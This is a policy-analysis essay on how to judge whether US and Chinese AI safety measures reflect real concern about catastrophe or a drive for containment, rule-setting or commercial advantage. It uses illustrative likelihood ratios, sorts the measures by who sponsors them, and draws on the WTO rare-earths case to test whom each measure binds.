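# How to tell AI rule-setting ambition from genuine concern about catastrophic risk

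## The accusation and what would count as evidence

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or vast damage. This could result from misuse, such as using an AI model to mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or from humans losing control of the system. Since 2023, governments have passed laws, restricted exports and signed declarations with this danger in mind. The United States and China, which build the most capable models, disagree about what such measures are for. Many Chinese officials and state newspapers, along with some Chinese scholars, hold the containment reading, which is that Western AI safety talk serves to hold back China's AI. They often also accuse the West of wanting to write the AI rules that everyone else will have to follow.

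Both charges are about motive, which nobody can observe directly. People can observe conduct, such as who proposes a measure, which companies it binds, and what the proposer gives up for it. The practical problem is to work out which conduct should change a fair-minded person's opinion, and by how much.

### A danger that both countries describe

The accusation is harder to believe because Chinese as well as American leaders worry about AI catastrophe. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by technical and policy leaders in both countries and found concern in each about AI escaping human control. For instance, a Chinese standards committee told AI providers to be cautious with any model that can deceive humans or copy itself. Because Wasil and Durgin searched for such statements, their collection shows that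 the concern exists in China but not how common it is.

More recent Chinese work uses much the same vocabulary. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by a Chinese-led group with a co-leader from Cambridge, defines catastrophic and existential risks as widespread, hard to reverse and possibly threatening to humanity's survival. It names loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also acknowledges that the evidence comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgement, and that nobody yet understands well what would trigger such a disaster.

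Some of the evidence is more concrete. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Security analyses by AI companies also indicate that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. China nominated a member of the panel that advised on the report.

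Still, when a danger is known mostly from tests and expert opinion, people can easily disagree about which part of it matters most. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University, in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose blast and fallout can be measured. Dong argues that because no one can settle what the greatest AI risk is, each power promotes the definition that suits it. American talk of existential risk from frontier models (the most capable models of their time) presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Dong applies the same analysis to Beijing, whose description of AI safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. Dong adds that none of this makes the dangers unreal. A warning can be both true and useful to the person who gives it, so finding an interest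 behind it settles little.

### What the containment reading claims

On 22 July 2026, the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times published a full statement of the containment reading in an editorial, *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* The editorial responded to *China’s AI play is different from America’s*, a New York Times column by the American commentator Ross Douthat. Douthat had proposed that the United States treats frontier models as something like nuclear weapons, a destructive power to guard closely, while China treats them as something like nuclear energy, a lower-risk technology to share and sell.

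The editors base their case on the analogy, though they call it imprecise. They write that some people in the West believe advanced AI will give whoever controls it an overwhelming military, economic and intelligence advantage. Those people conclude that the United States must keep its lead whatever the consequences and treat any country that catches up as a threat. The editors trace three policies to this conclusion: export controls on advanced chips, tighter access to the best American models, and suspicion of open-source AI. They think the policies will fail because anyone can copy and retrain a model at relatively low cost. They prefer the "nuclear energy" approach, in which countries accept a dangerous technology and manage it through shared standards and safety regulation.

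The editors say outright that China does not deny AI's risks, so their complaint is about what Washington does in the name of risk. The nuclear analogy supports their conclusion less than they suggest. Douthat recalls that both superpowers exported civilian nuclear technology during the Cold War while keeping control over the weapons. It is not obvious how to separate civilian from dangerous uses of a freely downloadable model, since a hospital and an attacker may use the same file.

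Other Chinese writers go further and treat the alarm itself as a pretext. The columnist Ding Gang, in Global Times' *What is behind the rise of ‘China AI threat’ narrative* (2025), compares talk of a Chinese AI threat to CoCom, the Western committee that kept advanced technology from communist countries during the Cold War. Science and Technology Daily's *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026) describes American rhetoric as political justification for further efforts to "contain and suppress" Chinese technology. The academics Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, in an article in CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI*, a Washington think tank's guide to Chinese debates, treat AI leadership as an instrument of American hegemony.

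A milder version of the accusation is harder to dismiss. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, takes AI risk seriously and has discussed it with Western scientists for years. Fu (2025), in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, argues that American efforts to block China's technological progress damage the atmosphere for safety cooperation. Official statements mostly take this milder form. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) asks that AI always remain under human control and also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, reported that President Xi Jinping criticized the "overstretching" of national security when he spoke in Shanghai in July 2026. China again combined concern about AI with opposition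 to American policy in September 2026, when the minister of state security listed six AI dangers while Beijing rejected American calls for a slowdown, as Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, noted.

The containment reading is less common in China than the editorials suggest, at least among people who follow technology. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, examined 61 mainland Chinese pieces about four Western essays on advanced AI and found that 85% took no position for or against the essays. Many summarised the warnings earnestly. The 85% figure needs some discounting because readers saw a version of the essays with much of the provocation removed. Only 43% of the pieces mentioned competition between the two countries, a central theme of all four essays, and several editors had cut or softened passages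 hostile to the Chinese Communist Party. Even so, these writers could have called the warnings a trick, and most did not.

### Four motives that the dispute runs together

People tend to use the word "containment" for every self-interested reason an American might have for an AI rule. There are at least three such reasons, besides the wish to prevent a disaster, and they can conflict. One way to distinguish them is to ask what outcome would satisfy someone motivated by each.

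A measure's sponsor is the person, company, legislature or agency that proposes or adopts it. Risk concern is the desire to prevent catastrophe, whoever would cause it. A sponsor moved only by risk concern would be content with a safety rule drafted in Beijing, provided it worked. Rule-setting ambition is the desire for one's own country or bloc to write the rules that others must follow. An American sponsor with this ambition would object to a rule drafted in Beijing, but could accept Chinese AI flourishing under American rules. Containment is the desire to slow China's AI, which a ban on selling equipment can do without any safety rule. Commercial advantage is the use of rules to burden competitors more than oneself, and it may have nothing to do with China, since the competitor may be another American company.

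American strategists distinguish between containing Chinese AI and setting the rules for AI. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, observe that tools for slowing Chinese AI, however well they work, don't determine who writes the rules in the markets where China already sells. They want Washington to compete for that role because a country that sets standards can consolidate its technological lead and keep its companies' edge abroad. Part of the rule-setting ambition in American policy is therefore stated openly in published advice, where Chinese critics can read it.

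Wong and Fedasiuk make the same charge against Beijing, and their example shows how a rule can give a country's companies a commercial advantage. A Chinese standard requires developers to sample 4,000 items from any body of training data and to reject the source if more than 5% contain "illegal and negative" information, which includes politically unwelcome material. If other countries copied the standard, Chinese products would already comply, while an American company would have to build a separate version, leave the market, or accept the censorship. China has also begun to build its own institutions. Ng and Chan report that 29 countries signed an agreement with it in July 2026 to set up an AI cooperation organisation, with headquarters in Shanghai according to state media. If rule-setting ambition discredits a safety proposal, it discredits proposals from both governments.

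Rule-setting ambition and concern about catastrophic risk probably can't be cleanly separated, because people can have both motives. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of frontier models, is an example. In a statement on the Governor of California (2025) site, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, spoke of both "commonsense guardrails" against risk and California as a "global leader". *California enacts landmark AI safety law setting national precedent* quotes Governor Gavin Newsom calling the law a blueprint for AI policies "beyond our borders". The AI company Anthropic supported the law. Datamation's *Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California’s First AI Safety Regulations* reports that the company said it already had similar safeguards and that the law would stop competitors from gaining by cutting corners. That last point reflects both concern about risk and commercial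 advantage, and there may be no fact about which came first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, combines motives in another way. Duff describes him as one of the most vocal advocates of chip export controls against China, and he has also written at length about the catastrophic risks of AI in general.

It is therefore more useful to ask how much each motive shapes a particular measure than whether a sponsor "really" cares about safety or "really" wants to hold China back. The test is to imagine the sponsor without the motive and ask whether the measure would still exist in the same form. If Amodei stopped worrying about catastrophe, would the support for SB 53 survive? Would the support for chip controls? The answers could easily differ, so a verdict on one measure does not carry over to the other.

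### When evidence separates motives

Intelligence analysts often face this kind of problem, and one of their methods is useful here. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the CIA veteran Richards Heuer tells analysts to write the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then judge each item's "diagnosticity", meaning how well it helps to tell the explanations apart. Dhami et al. (2019) describe the technique as a guard against confirmation bias, the habit of collecting whatever fits the view one already holds. *Improving Intelligence Analysis* also warns that a large amount of evidence that fits a favourite explanation may fit a different one too, which applies to everyone in this dispute.

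The likelihood ratio puts a number on diagnosticity. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if one motive does most of the work, divided by the probability of seeing it if another motive does. A ratio near 1 means that the evidence should change nobody's mind. The rule for using it is short:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

For simplicity, we assume that every measure is either rival-only or even-handed, the two kinds that matter most here. A rival-only measure constrains foreign competitors and leaves domestic developers free. An even-handed measure binds firms in the sponsor's own country at least as tightly as foreign rivals. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

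| Motive doing most of the work | Chance of a rival-only measure | Chance of an even-handed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Containment of China | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Risk concern | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Rule-setting ambition | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Commercial advantage has no row because the answer depends on where the feared competitor is.

An observer who thinks containment and risk concern equally likely should become more confident in containment, going from 50% to 60%, after learning that the sponsor chose a rival-only measure, because the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. If the sponsor had chosen an even-handed measure, the ratio would have been 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25, and confidence in containment should have dropped to 20%. An observer in Beijing might begin at 80% and one in Washington at 20%. They would end with different levels of confidence, but if they accept the table, they must move in the same direction.

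### Why a rival-only measure proves little

The first of those calculations depends entirely on the figure of 0.6. When people who sincerely fear catastrophe restrict only the rival, it is usually because they believe the rival is less careful. If a sponsor who fears catastrophe thinks that American companies will test a dangerous model before release and Chinese companies will not, the sponsor should restrict the Chinese companies.

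Many Americans hold some form of this belief. Douthat sees "some Chinese lip service to risk and safety" and little behind it. Wong and Fedasiuk think Chinese regulators have viewed model safety primarily as regime security, but grant that the regulators share some aims with Washington, such as stopping bioterrorists. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, goes further and suspects that China would sign limits on AI, ignore them at home, and profit as everyone else slowed down (NIPP, 2026). This is the containment reading with the roles reversed, so that Beijing uses safety to hold back a rival. If so, an even-handed agreement would bind only one side in practice, and a sponsor concerned about risk would look for something that works without China's consent.

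The belief may be wrong. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian reports from years of unofficial talks that Chinese and American experts share similar fears about cyberattacks, biological misuse and loss of control. But for judging motive, it only matters whether the sponsor sincerely holds the belief. A sponsor who regarded Chinese developers as no less careful than American ones would have little safety reason to restrict them alone. If the chance that genuine concern would lead such a sponsor to do so is 0.2 instead of 0.6, the likelihood ratio becomes 4.5, which moves the observer's estimate from 50% to 82%.

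The belief that China is reckless is also convenient. A sponsor who wanted to contain China would profess it too, and might come to hold it without noticing that it suited that aim. So when a sponsor calls China reckless, that is almost no evidence of genuine concern. It would be more useful to know whether the restriction would loosen if China showed that it was careful.

Chinese critics often point instead to an accumulation of measures. The introduction to an interview in Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) describes nearly a decade of mounting pressure that began in Donald Trump's first term, when Washington put the telecoms company Huawei on its trade blacklist. Ten rival-only measures at a ratio of 1.5 each would multiply to about 58, but only if each measure were a separate piece of evidence. One settled belief that China is careless would predict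 all ten, so together they count for more than one measure but far less than ten.

The decision to restrict Huawei came before catastrophic AI risk had any real place in American policy, so concern about that risk cannot explain it. The decision is fair evidence that Washington had other reasons to restrict Chinese technology, and an observer may reasonably start out thinking containment a more likely motive for later measures. But it cannot show why a different sponsor proposed a different measure years later.

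### Why an even-handed measure leaves rule-setting standing

Someone whose main aim is to keep China behind has a strong reason to avoid even-handed measures, because slowing American companies shrinks the American lead. An illustrative probability that such a person would support an even-handed measure is 0.1. It should not be zero, because an equal limit on both countries, agreed while one is ahead, can preserve the lead. Still, if a sponsor accepts real constraints on its own country's developers, containment becomes a poor explanation for its support.

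An even-handed measure is much weaker evidence against rule-setting ambition than against containment. When the alternative is risk concern, such a measure lowers an observer's confidence in containment from 50% to 20% in the table, but lowers confidence in rule-setting only from 50% to 43%. A government that hopes to write the world's rules needs a law at home as a model, and foreign governments are unlikely to copy restrictions that its own companies escape.

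American politicians have said as much. In November 2023, Kamala Harris announced in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that AI developers would have to submit safety test results to the US government, and said that such domestic policies were intended to "serve as a model for global policy". Newsom's talk of a blueprint is another example. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that California, home to many of the largest AI companies, has huge influence over national and even global AI policy, and that other governments might follow SB 53. A critic could quote Newsom to argue that the law is a bid to shape other countries' rules, but a Chinese critic who called it an attempt to contain China would have to explain why it applies to California's own companies.

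The two charges therefore need different evidence, and no single observation will settle either. The first test is who is behind a measure, since the probabilities in the table differ between sponsors. Science and Technology Daily reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ranked China's overtaking the United States in AI as a bigger risk than safety or job losses. This is strong evidence about Bessent but weak evidence about a state senator in Sacramento. The second test is whom the measure binds, and the third is what the sponsor gives up, because declarations that require little sacrifice are about equally probable under every motive. The fourth is whether the restriction fits the danger it names, which is especially hard to judge for chip export controls. The last two are what the government does when safety conflicts with the national lead, and what it offers the rival in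 return. All six tests can be applied to the September 2026 proposal to slow AI, which Beijing promptly rejected.

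## Identify who is behind the measure

"The West" is too broad a label to identify who is behind a measure or what their motive is. Even an observer in Beijing who treats the whole United States as one sponsor will see it act inconsistently. Over the past year, it has called for AI to slow down and refused to slow it. It has also approved the sale of powerful chips to China, then held angry hearings about chips reaching China. No single motive explains all of this well, so the observer will be tempted to focus on the actions that fit one motive and explain away the rest.

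It is better to look for the people who wanted a measure and could bring it about. They usually come from a few constituencies, groups with their own aims in Western AI politics, such as state legislators or AI company employees. Some Chinese commentators think sorting people this way is a waste of time because they believe the groups all want the same thing, despite their quarrels.

### The case for one American bloc

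Global Times published the fullest version of that view on 16 September 2026. Days earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called on AI companies to slow down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, had voiced support. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, answered that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reported that several Chinese experts believe both camps want to contain China's AI and preserve American dominance in technology.

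The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told the newspaper that officials want to uphold American hegemony and that companies talk of slowing down to put pressure on a competitor. "When you are ahead and it gets harder to stay ahead," Ma said, you want everyone else to slow down. Ma predicted that no company would actually slow down. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, thinks executives and politicians agree that AI will decide whether American hegemony lasts. Li sees warnings about runaway AI as a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments have not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, attributed the whole debate to zero-sum thinking, in which Americans expect other countries to treat them as they would treat others.

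The best evidence for this view comes from Amodei, the best-known American advocate of slowing down. In the letter that asked companies to slow down, he also asked Washington to strengthen controls on chip exports to China and crack down on distillation (training one AI model on another's outputs) by Chinese labs. According to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as far as the American lead allowed.

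That shows the lead limits what Amodei will give up for safety, but not that the lead is the reason for the proposal. Similarly, someone who gives to charity only what is left after rent isn't giving in order to pay the rent.

More generally, even if a wish to contain China could produce both Amodei's position and Johnson's, the two positions are different evidence about motive. Suppose Qi's experts are right that a person bent on containment is equally likely to call for a slowdown or to reject one, and that a person concerned about risk would call for one nine times out of ten. A call to slow down then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, and an observer who began at 50% should drop to 36% confidence that containment is the motive. A refusal has a ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5, and should raise that confidence to 83%. These numbers are made up, but the point does not depend on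 them.

The experts also describe two different motives, commercial advantage and national power. Ma describes a company that wants everyone else to slow down while it keeps running. Such a company would be as pleased if OpenAI slowed down as if a lab in Beijing did. Li's account is mostly about national power, and a sponsor with that motive would want OpenAI to speed up.

### Who wants what in American AI politics

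*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts the people who shape American AI policy into six factions by belief, from a "Tech Right" that resists regulation to several kinds of populist. Sorting them by role is more useful here because a person's role determines which measures they can bring about.

| Constituency | What most of its members want | Whom they oppose |
|---|---|---|
| White House and congressional leaders | American leadership in AI, with few binding rules | Advocates of a slowdown |
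| National-security officials | AI for military and intelligence use, and advanced technology kept from rivals | Companies that limit military use or sell to China |
| AI companies | Rules that suit their own products, which differ | One another |
| Their employees | Varied; some want much more caution | Sometimes their employers |
| State legislators | Safety duties for developers | Industry-funded political groups |
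| Safety campaigners | Binding guardrails | Developers and officials who resist them |
| Chip sellers | Access to every large market, including China | Supporters of export controls |

Donald Trump's conduct counts against the view that Washington uses fear of AI catastrophe as a pretext. In September he likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" and said, according to Chen, that whoever won the AI race "wins". On 14 September he phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference, and called the alarm about runaway AI a "hoax". The newsletter writer Zhou Zhou (2026) recounts the call in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*. A president who relied on that fear to justify containing China would have little reason to ridicule it in public.

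The administration does not agree on containment either. It approved the export to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not its most advanced (ABC News, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argues for tight controls on chipmaking equipment. In July, Bessent, the Treasury secretary, threatened to sanction Chinese AI models for alleged theft of intellectual property, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed the threat (Stanciuc, *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back*, 2026). By November, Bessent was publicly accusing Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, of failing to keep Nvidia's best chips out of China (PBS News, *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips*, 2026).

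The harshest critics of chip sales are in Congress. When Huang testified to a Senate committee on 3 December, its Republican chairman and its senior Democrat both treated the matter as one of national security, a position that doesn't depend on a theory of AI catastrophe. The Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, said Huang had raised Nvidia's profits "by putting America's national security at risk", according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

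Security agencies can differ in how they treat the same company. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on military use, but the National Security Agency kept using the company's Mythos model, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). In June the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to block all non-Americans, including its own foreign staff, from its two newest models. Anthropic withdrew the models from all customers and disputed the government's reasoning. This dispute makes it less likely that the company and the government were following a common plan.

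**Anthropic and its American critics.** The charge that safety talk hides self-interest is as common in Washington and San Francisco as in Beijing, but the American critics see different victims. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, said that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain, and Sacks thought the victims were American startups. The Fudan analysts record that Sacks later accused Anthropic of trying to suppress cheaper open-source models, and that Altman dismissed its approach as "fear-based marketing".

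The two companies have also fought over legislation. In spring 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would shield developers who published a safety plan from liability for a catastrophe, such as one that killed 100 people, unless they caused it intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill and supported a rival one that required safety plans and incident reports (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*).

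Leaders of the same company can back different policies. By September Altman was supporting a slowdown, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million, jointly with Anna Brockman, to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that may spend unlimited amounts on elections). Gage describes the network's aim as a single federal law that overrides state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reported that such groups also aim to punish lawmakers who push state rules. Much of the money went into one congressional primary, in which Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, together spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Bores lost the primary in June. The spending figure comes from The Intercept, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super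 PAC* (2026).

**Nvidia and Anthropic.** The clearest conflict of interest is over chips. Huang has complained that a Chinese AI market worth $50 billion was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", and argues that a ban would push China to build its own chips and hand customers to Huawei. Amodei wants the United States to sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Each position serves the company's commercial interests, since Nvidia earns money when Chinese labs buy its chips and Anthropic competes with those labs' models. Huang made a version of the Chinese accusation himself in September, when he asked about the panic over AI and cybersecurity, "What better way to create demand than by manufacturing a problem?" Zhou Zhou, who quotes the remark,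 points out that Nvidia had just reported $89 billion in quarterly revenue from data centres, so Huang had a large stake in dismissing the panic.

**Employees and campaigners.** Some people in these debates have much less to gain from either containment or sales. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Other employees of AI companies have signed an open letter. Coxon had worked beside the people the warning describes and was leaving, so it is more informative about their beliefs than a company's own statement. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, cites the resignation in arguing that the United States and China should make safety a shared priority. Hyams sits on the board of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports AI guardrails.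 Campaigners like this don't fit the containment reading well, and they have money. Gage counted $44.4 million in spending by safety and populist super PACs up to 6 November 2026, compared with $27.9 million by Tech Right super PACs.

### What the bloc reading gets right

Nearly everyone in the table invokes China. Johnson cites it to reject a moratorium, and Amodei cites it to limit one. Huang says chip sales will stop America from ceding "AI infrastructure leadership to China", and Rubio says chip controls will keep America ahead. Leading the Future's backers believe that regulation helps China. An OpenAI spokesperson, explaining the company's position on liability in Illinois, hoped that state laws would help the United States continue to lead. Because people invoke China for and against the same measures, readers can infer little from these appeals about what any of them wants. Readers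 can infer what these people think will persuade Washington, and a Chinese reader is entitled to find that worrying.

Some Americans find it worrying too. The Common Dreams opinion piece *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (2026) accuses the government and large technology companies of using fear of China to sell data centre construction to a doubtful public. It identifies a domestic interest, but its complaint about the rhetoric is close to that of Global Times.

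Coalitions also form around that shared fear. Guancha's *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026), a Chinese account of how hawkish America's AI companies have become, draws on a Guardian report. It describes an odd alliance between AI safety advocates and neoconservatives, who are both wary of China, and notes that AI companies have hired former Biden and Trump administration officials to shape their policies. But it also finds differences among the companies' leaders. It calls Amodei the loudest advocate of a hard line, and says that Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg treat the contest mostly as business and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind seldom mentions China in public.

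Outsiders also have to deal with what these people produce together. A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy a chip is in the same position whether the official who refused the licence feared a rogue AI or a strong China. For a government deciding how many chip factories to build, the combined effect of American policy may be all that matters. But the sponsor's identity matters in deciding whether to take a particular safety proposal seriously.

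### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle named this kind of coalition "bootleggers and Baptists". Some places in the American South banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from it because it shut their legal competitors for a day. The two groups did not need to meet or even approve of each other. Politicians could repeat the Baptists' arguments in public while the bootleggers benefited. Yandle thought that regulations with both kinds of support were the most likely to pass and to last.

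Chip export controls also draw supporters with different motives. A campaigner may support them for fear that a careless developer will lose control of an AI system, a senator for fear of China's army, and an AI company because its Chinese competitors need the chips. Nvidia loses sales under the controls, as a shopkeeper does under a Sunday closing law. Global Times' experts are therefore right to look for bootleggers, who stand to profit, behind a moral argument, but wrong to infer that there are no Baptists, who sincerely believe it.

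Yandle's idea also suggests examining a rule's details, because people with money at stake care about them, while people with a moral aim mostly care that the rule exists and works. The Illinois bill that OpenAI backed had a shield against lawsuits for the first group and a duty to publish a safety plan for the second. The law professor Gabriel Weil told Munis that developers would get nearly total protection in return for a very weak requirement. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reports that a month later an OpenAI representative told the state senate that the company did not support the shield, so backing a bill evidently does not mean wanting every clause in it.

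The metaphor is limited because one person can play both parts. Zhou Zhou points out that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn invested in Anthropic in 2021, and that Moskovitz's philanthropic money also supports Coefficient Giving, whose grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Moskovitz may have invested to make AI safer, or the investment may have made Anthropic's view of safety more persuasive, and probably both are partly true.

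### Chinese experts disagree as well

Naming "China" as a sponsor requires as much care as naming "the West". Two days before Qi's article, the same newspaper quoted Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai. Xin told Chen that containing China was taking up more of Washington's attention, while safety and long-term risks were "in danger of being pushed aside". This conflicts with what Li said, because if containment crowds out safety, safety can hardly be a cover for containment.

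Several prominent experts treat the danger as common ground. Fu, the former vice foreign minister, recalls telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that if the two countries used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". Fu counts geopolitical interference as an AI safety problem in itself. At a Paris meeting in 2025, Fu disagreed with the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio about open-source models. Fu thinks they expose weaknesses sooner, while Bengio fears bad actors could misuse them. They were arguing about how to make AI safe, and neither needed to question the other's motives.

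Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University is more critical of Washington's language than of its scientists. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) objects to treating every aspect of AI governance as containment or ideological rivalry, and proposes channels for reporting serious AI incidents and joint discussion of safety testing. Sun Chenghao, whose work the same Tsinghua centre publishes, has also written about how the two countries could expand AI cooperation. Such proposals make sense only if at least some Americans are sincerely concerned about AI risk.

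The Fudan analysts are more suspicious, but they mostly suspect commercial motives. They note that on 1 June 2026 Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and on 4 June it published its call for an optional, coordinated pause. The timing is weak evidence, since a company that warns about AI every year will eventually do so near a share sale. Their better point is that Amodei did not sign the 2023 open letter calling on labs to pause for six months.

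Huang Tiejun, who chairs the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, did sign it, and has since said that building stronger defences is better than slowing AI's capabilities. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* compares his views with those of Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory, who wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate. Many Chinese developers, by contrast, dismiss the American alarm as hypocrisy, Lin (2026) reported from the industry in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*.

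Public statements from Chinese experts need careful reading because these experts generally avoid contradicting the Communist Party, though they have some freedom on questions its leaders have not settled. The essay on Chinese scientists points out that most of the speeches it cites were given in Chinese to Chinese audiences, with no English publicity, so they would make poor propaganda for foreigners.

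### Assigning a measure to its sponsors

The following steps turn a complaint about a country into a question about people:

1. Describe the measure as one decision, with a date. "American AI policy" is too broad, while "the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic of 12 June 2026" is about right.
2. Find out who drafted it, who had the power to adopt it and who could have stopped it. Leave out those who only applauded.
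3. Look for whoever asked for the clauses that cost a competitor money or bind a foreign country. They may not be the people who made the speeches.
4. Check what each of these people wanted before the measure appeared, and who fought them over it.
5. Imagine each of them walking away. If the measure would have died or changed, that person's motive needs testing, separately from the others'.

The statement of AI safety principles that American executives agreed to at the White House on 29 September 2026 shows why it matters who is behind a measure. Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*, relays reports that Zuckerberg drafted it and Huang helped win the AI companies' support. Both have largely dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence. The executives posed with Trump to give the impression of a united industry, but just after they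 agreed to sign, Huang and others challenged Amodei over his public warnings, and Amodei replied that it was important to be honest. A critic who wants to know why the statement takes the form it does should therefore begin with Zuckerberg and Huang. The statement would probably have been much the same if Amodei had refused to sign.

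## Check whom the measure binds

A measure passes the even-handedness test if it binds developers in the sponsor's own country at least as tightly as foreign ones, both on paper and in practice. A sponsor who only wants to keep China behind has little reason to accept real limits at home.

Trade lawyers have worked on the same problem for decades, because governments that restrict trade often claim a higher purpose than protecting their own industries. The lawyers' best-developed answer comes from a case that China lost.

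### The rare-earths case

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must follow, generally forbids export quotas. Article XX(g) makes an exception for trade restrictions that conserve a natural resource that can run out, but only if they are "made effective in conjunction with restrictions on domestic production or consumption". Under this exception, a country that limits exports of a metal to conserve it must also limit mining or use at home.

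In a 1996 case about American gasoline rules, the WTO's Appellate Body, its highest tribunal, described this as a requirement of even-handedness. The judges wrote that a rule restricting imports alone would be "naked discrimination for protecting locally-produced goods", though they did not require identical treatment for domestic and foreign producers. The United States lost the case on other grounds.

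In 2012, the United States, the European Union and Japan complained about China's export restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. China mined more than nine-tenths of the world's supply. It taxed exports, capped the quantity that could leave the country and restricted which companies could sell abroad. China defended the caps under paragraph (g), saying that it was conserving a scarce resource and that it limited its own miners as well.

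A WTO panel rejected that defence in March 2014. It accepted that an export quota can sometimes serve conservation, but concluded that these quotas served industrial policy. Together, China's restrictions encouraged mining at home and reserved the metals for Chinese manufacturers. For example, if a country mines 100 tonnes and cuts its exports from 60 tonnes to 30, its own factories can buy another 30 tonnes, probably at a lower price, and no extra metal stays in the ground.

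The Appellate Body upheld the result that August but rejected the panel's view that a government must divide the burden of conservation equally between foreigners and its own people. The government must still impose real limits at home that work together with its limits on exports. The judges added that they could hardly imagine a measure that met those conditions and still burdened foreigners much more heavily. China dropped the quotas and the export duties in 2015.

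### What carries over to AI

The method suits AI because the judges compared the design of China's rules with their stated purpose and did not need to discover what any Chinese official privately wanted. An observer can do the same with an AI measure by checking whether developers at home face a limit, whether that limit has some force, and whether the limits at home and abroad reduce the same danger.

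A one-sided AI measure is weaker evidence of bad faith than a one-sided quota on metals. Restricting only foreign buyers does little to conserve a metal, because it is mined whoever buys it. But restricting only foreign AI developers could reduce the danger if they were the careless ones.

The WTO also treats each member as a single actor, but an observer has to judge each sponsor's motives separately. The US Commerce Department, which restricts chip sales to China, cannot cite California's AI law as proof of its good faith, especially when the White House has tried to stop states from passing such laws.

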